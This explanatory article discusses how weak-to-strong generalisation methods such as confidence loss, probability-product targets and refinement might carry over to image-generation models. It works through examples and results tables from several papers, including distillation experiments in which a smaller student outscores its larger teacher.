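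If the prompt were the input and a picture simply replaced the label as the answer, squared error would train the student to produce the average of all the pictures that suit a prompt such as "a dog on a beach", which is a blur.

### Why the confidence loss has no direct counterpart

The 2023 confidence loss trains a student partly towards its own top answer. This approach suits chess puzzles, because each puzzle has one best move and Burns and colleagues always used the supervisor's most likely move, even though they call chess a generative task. It suits image generation less well, because a prompt for a picture has no single best answer.

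The simplest adaptation would blend the weak denoiser's estimate with the student's own:

target = (1 − α) · D_weak + α · D_student

The student's distance from this target is (1 − α) · (D_student − D_weak), so each update points in the same direction as before but is smaller. The original loss avoids this by rounding the student's prediction to 0 or 1.

Rounding would make a generator's output less varied. Suppose that real pixels are white (+1) 60% of the time and black (−1) otherwise. From pure noise, the ideal estimate is the average pixel value, 0.2, which rounds to white. If the sampler rounds every estimate and takes very small steps, a pixel ends up black only when its starting noise is below about −0.9, which happens 18% of the time. The sampler therefore draws white 82% of the time instead of 60%.

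Balancing each batch, as the original loss does, would require a list of every kind of picture and how often each should appear.

Burns and colleagues suggest that another loss could perhaps be adapted for generative tasks. Its target multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales them to add up to 1. If the supervisor gives "yes" 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, the target is

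(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

In preliminary tests, this method beat plain training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. Its advantage is that it treats each example separately and needs no balancing across the batch.

For a generator, multiplying the two models' probabilities could reduce variety too. If the weak model draws white 60% of the time and the student 50%, the first target is 60%. If the student learns it fully and the process repeats, the next two targets are 69% and 77%, and the share of white keeps rising towards 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities would avoid this drift, but it gave no improvement in Burns and colleagues' tests.

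### Letting the strong model rewrite the answers

Language models also produce samples, and a strong model can be trained on a weak model's flawed text. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) taught strong models to answer questions like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. A strong model trained on such answers can learn the mistakes along with the style.

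Their theory treats the strong model as a mixture of possible behaviours, one of which is the desired one. The weak model has the right behaviour in a distorted form. Fine-tuning on weak answers, with a penalty of strength η for moving away from the original strong model, gives an expected error of at least

(1 / (1 + η))² · b_weak + (η / (1 + η))² · b_strong

where the b are the squared biases of the weak model and the original strong model. (A further term can only increase the bound.) If both are 0.4, no choice of η can bring the error below 0.2.

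This is consistent with the misfit theorem, although the assumptions differ. Somerstep and colleagues' student can represent the weak model's function exactly. With no penalty and enough data, it copies that function, so the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee a gain.

In their alternative, refinement, they put several weak answers into the strong model's prompt as examples, have it answer new questions, and then fine-tune it on those new answers. When GPT-3.5 refined Falcon's answers, it kept the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 10, as judged by GPT-4o, after training with Llama 2 7B as the weak model.

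| Training | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined answers | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak answers mixed with the strong model's own | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The last row is a substitute for the confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't use without access to GPT-4o-mini's weights. On mathematics problems, training GPT-3.5 directly on weak answers often made it substantially less accurate, while training it on refined answers improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined answers.

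Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, in a more general version of the theoretical model, neither refinement nor direct training reaches the truth even with unlimited training data. The strong model has to infer the desired behaviour from flawed examples and sometimes infers the wrong one. Suppose the right mixture is 80% of one behaviour and 20% of another, and the strong model mistakes each for the other 10% of the time. The first behaviour then makes up 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the refined answers.

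They also describe a procedure based on deconvolution, which recovers the original proportions from distorted data, and prove that it does reach the true values. In the example, someone who knew the confusion rate could recover 80% from 74%. But they call the procedure idealised and possibly impractical. The problem matters for image generators, which also have to get proportions right.

### Beating the teacher is weak evidence

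Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalisation has happened only if the student beats both its weak supervisor and a version of the strong model that received no weak supervision. In image generation, students sometimes beat much larger teachers, so even a win over the supervisor needs careful interpretation.

*Any-OPD* (August 2026) describes an ordinary distillation experiment in which the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev taught the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The student first trained on the teacher's pictures. It then generated its own pictures, and the teacher added noise to each one and redrew it. Further training made the student's pictures more like the redrawn versions, using the vision network DINOv2 to compare them. Comparing the two models' outputs number by number in the latent space made training collapse.

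The table gives six scores that estimate the appeal or quality of a picture, and DPG-Bench, a test of prompt-following.

| Measure | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.765 | 5.383 | 5.788 | 106% |
| ImageReward | 0.971 | 0.922 | 1.116 | 396% |
| PickScore | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.884 | 150% |
| HPSv3 | 11.19 | 9.12 | 10.97 | 89% |
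| UnifiedReward | 3.38 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 53% |
| UnifiedReward 2 | 3.35 | 3.21 | 3.26 | 36% |
| DPG-Bench | 83.84 | 84.58 | 84.71 | – |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the student's gain divided by its initial distance from the teacher. (The paper's abstract gives the student's initial PickScore as 0.846, but both results tables have 0.866.) The student overtook a teacher nearly five times its size on three of the six quality scores. It was already ahead on DPG-Bench before training began.

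The researchers' explanation is that the redrawn pictures combine the student's composition with the teacher's rendering, so the student can learn a combination that neither model has alone. If a small student can outscore a large teacher this way, a large student that outscores a small teacher may not have drawn on any hidden ability.

Which model counts as the weaker one can depend on the metric. A second teacher, Z-Image, with 6 billion parameters, had a slightly lower PickScore than the untrained student (0.864 against 0.866) but a higher GenEval score (74.9 against 70.7). After training, the student's PickScore rose to 0.872 and its GenEval score to 71.5.

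PGR has the same problem because it needs one measure on which the supervisor is clearly below the ceiling, and different measures of a generator can differ even in how they rank the models.

Checking whether a student has copied its supervisor's errors is also harder. With labels, Burns and colleagues could count how often the student gave the same wrong answer as its supervisor. Two generators can draw equally good dogs that differ in every pixel, so comparing finished pictures reveals little. Comparing the two denoisers' estimates for the same noisy image would be more informative and measure the misfit between them directly.

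A ceiling can be measured for some generators. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) describes students that start from random weights and learn only from samples generated by a teacher. The comparisons, made mainly by FID, include models of the same architecture and size trained on real images. This is not a weak-to-strong experiment, because most of the students share their teacher's architecture and are the same size or two to five times smaller. If the student were larger than its teacher, the same comparison would give a PGR for FID, though FID does not measure whether each picture matches its prompt.
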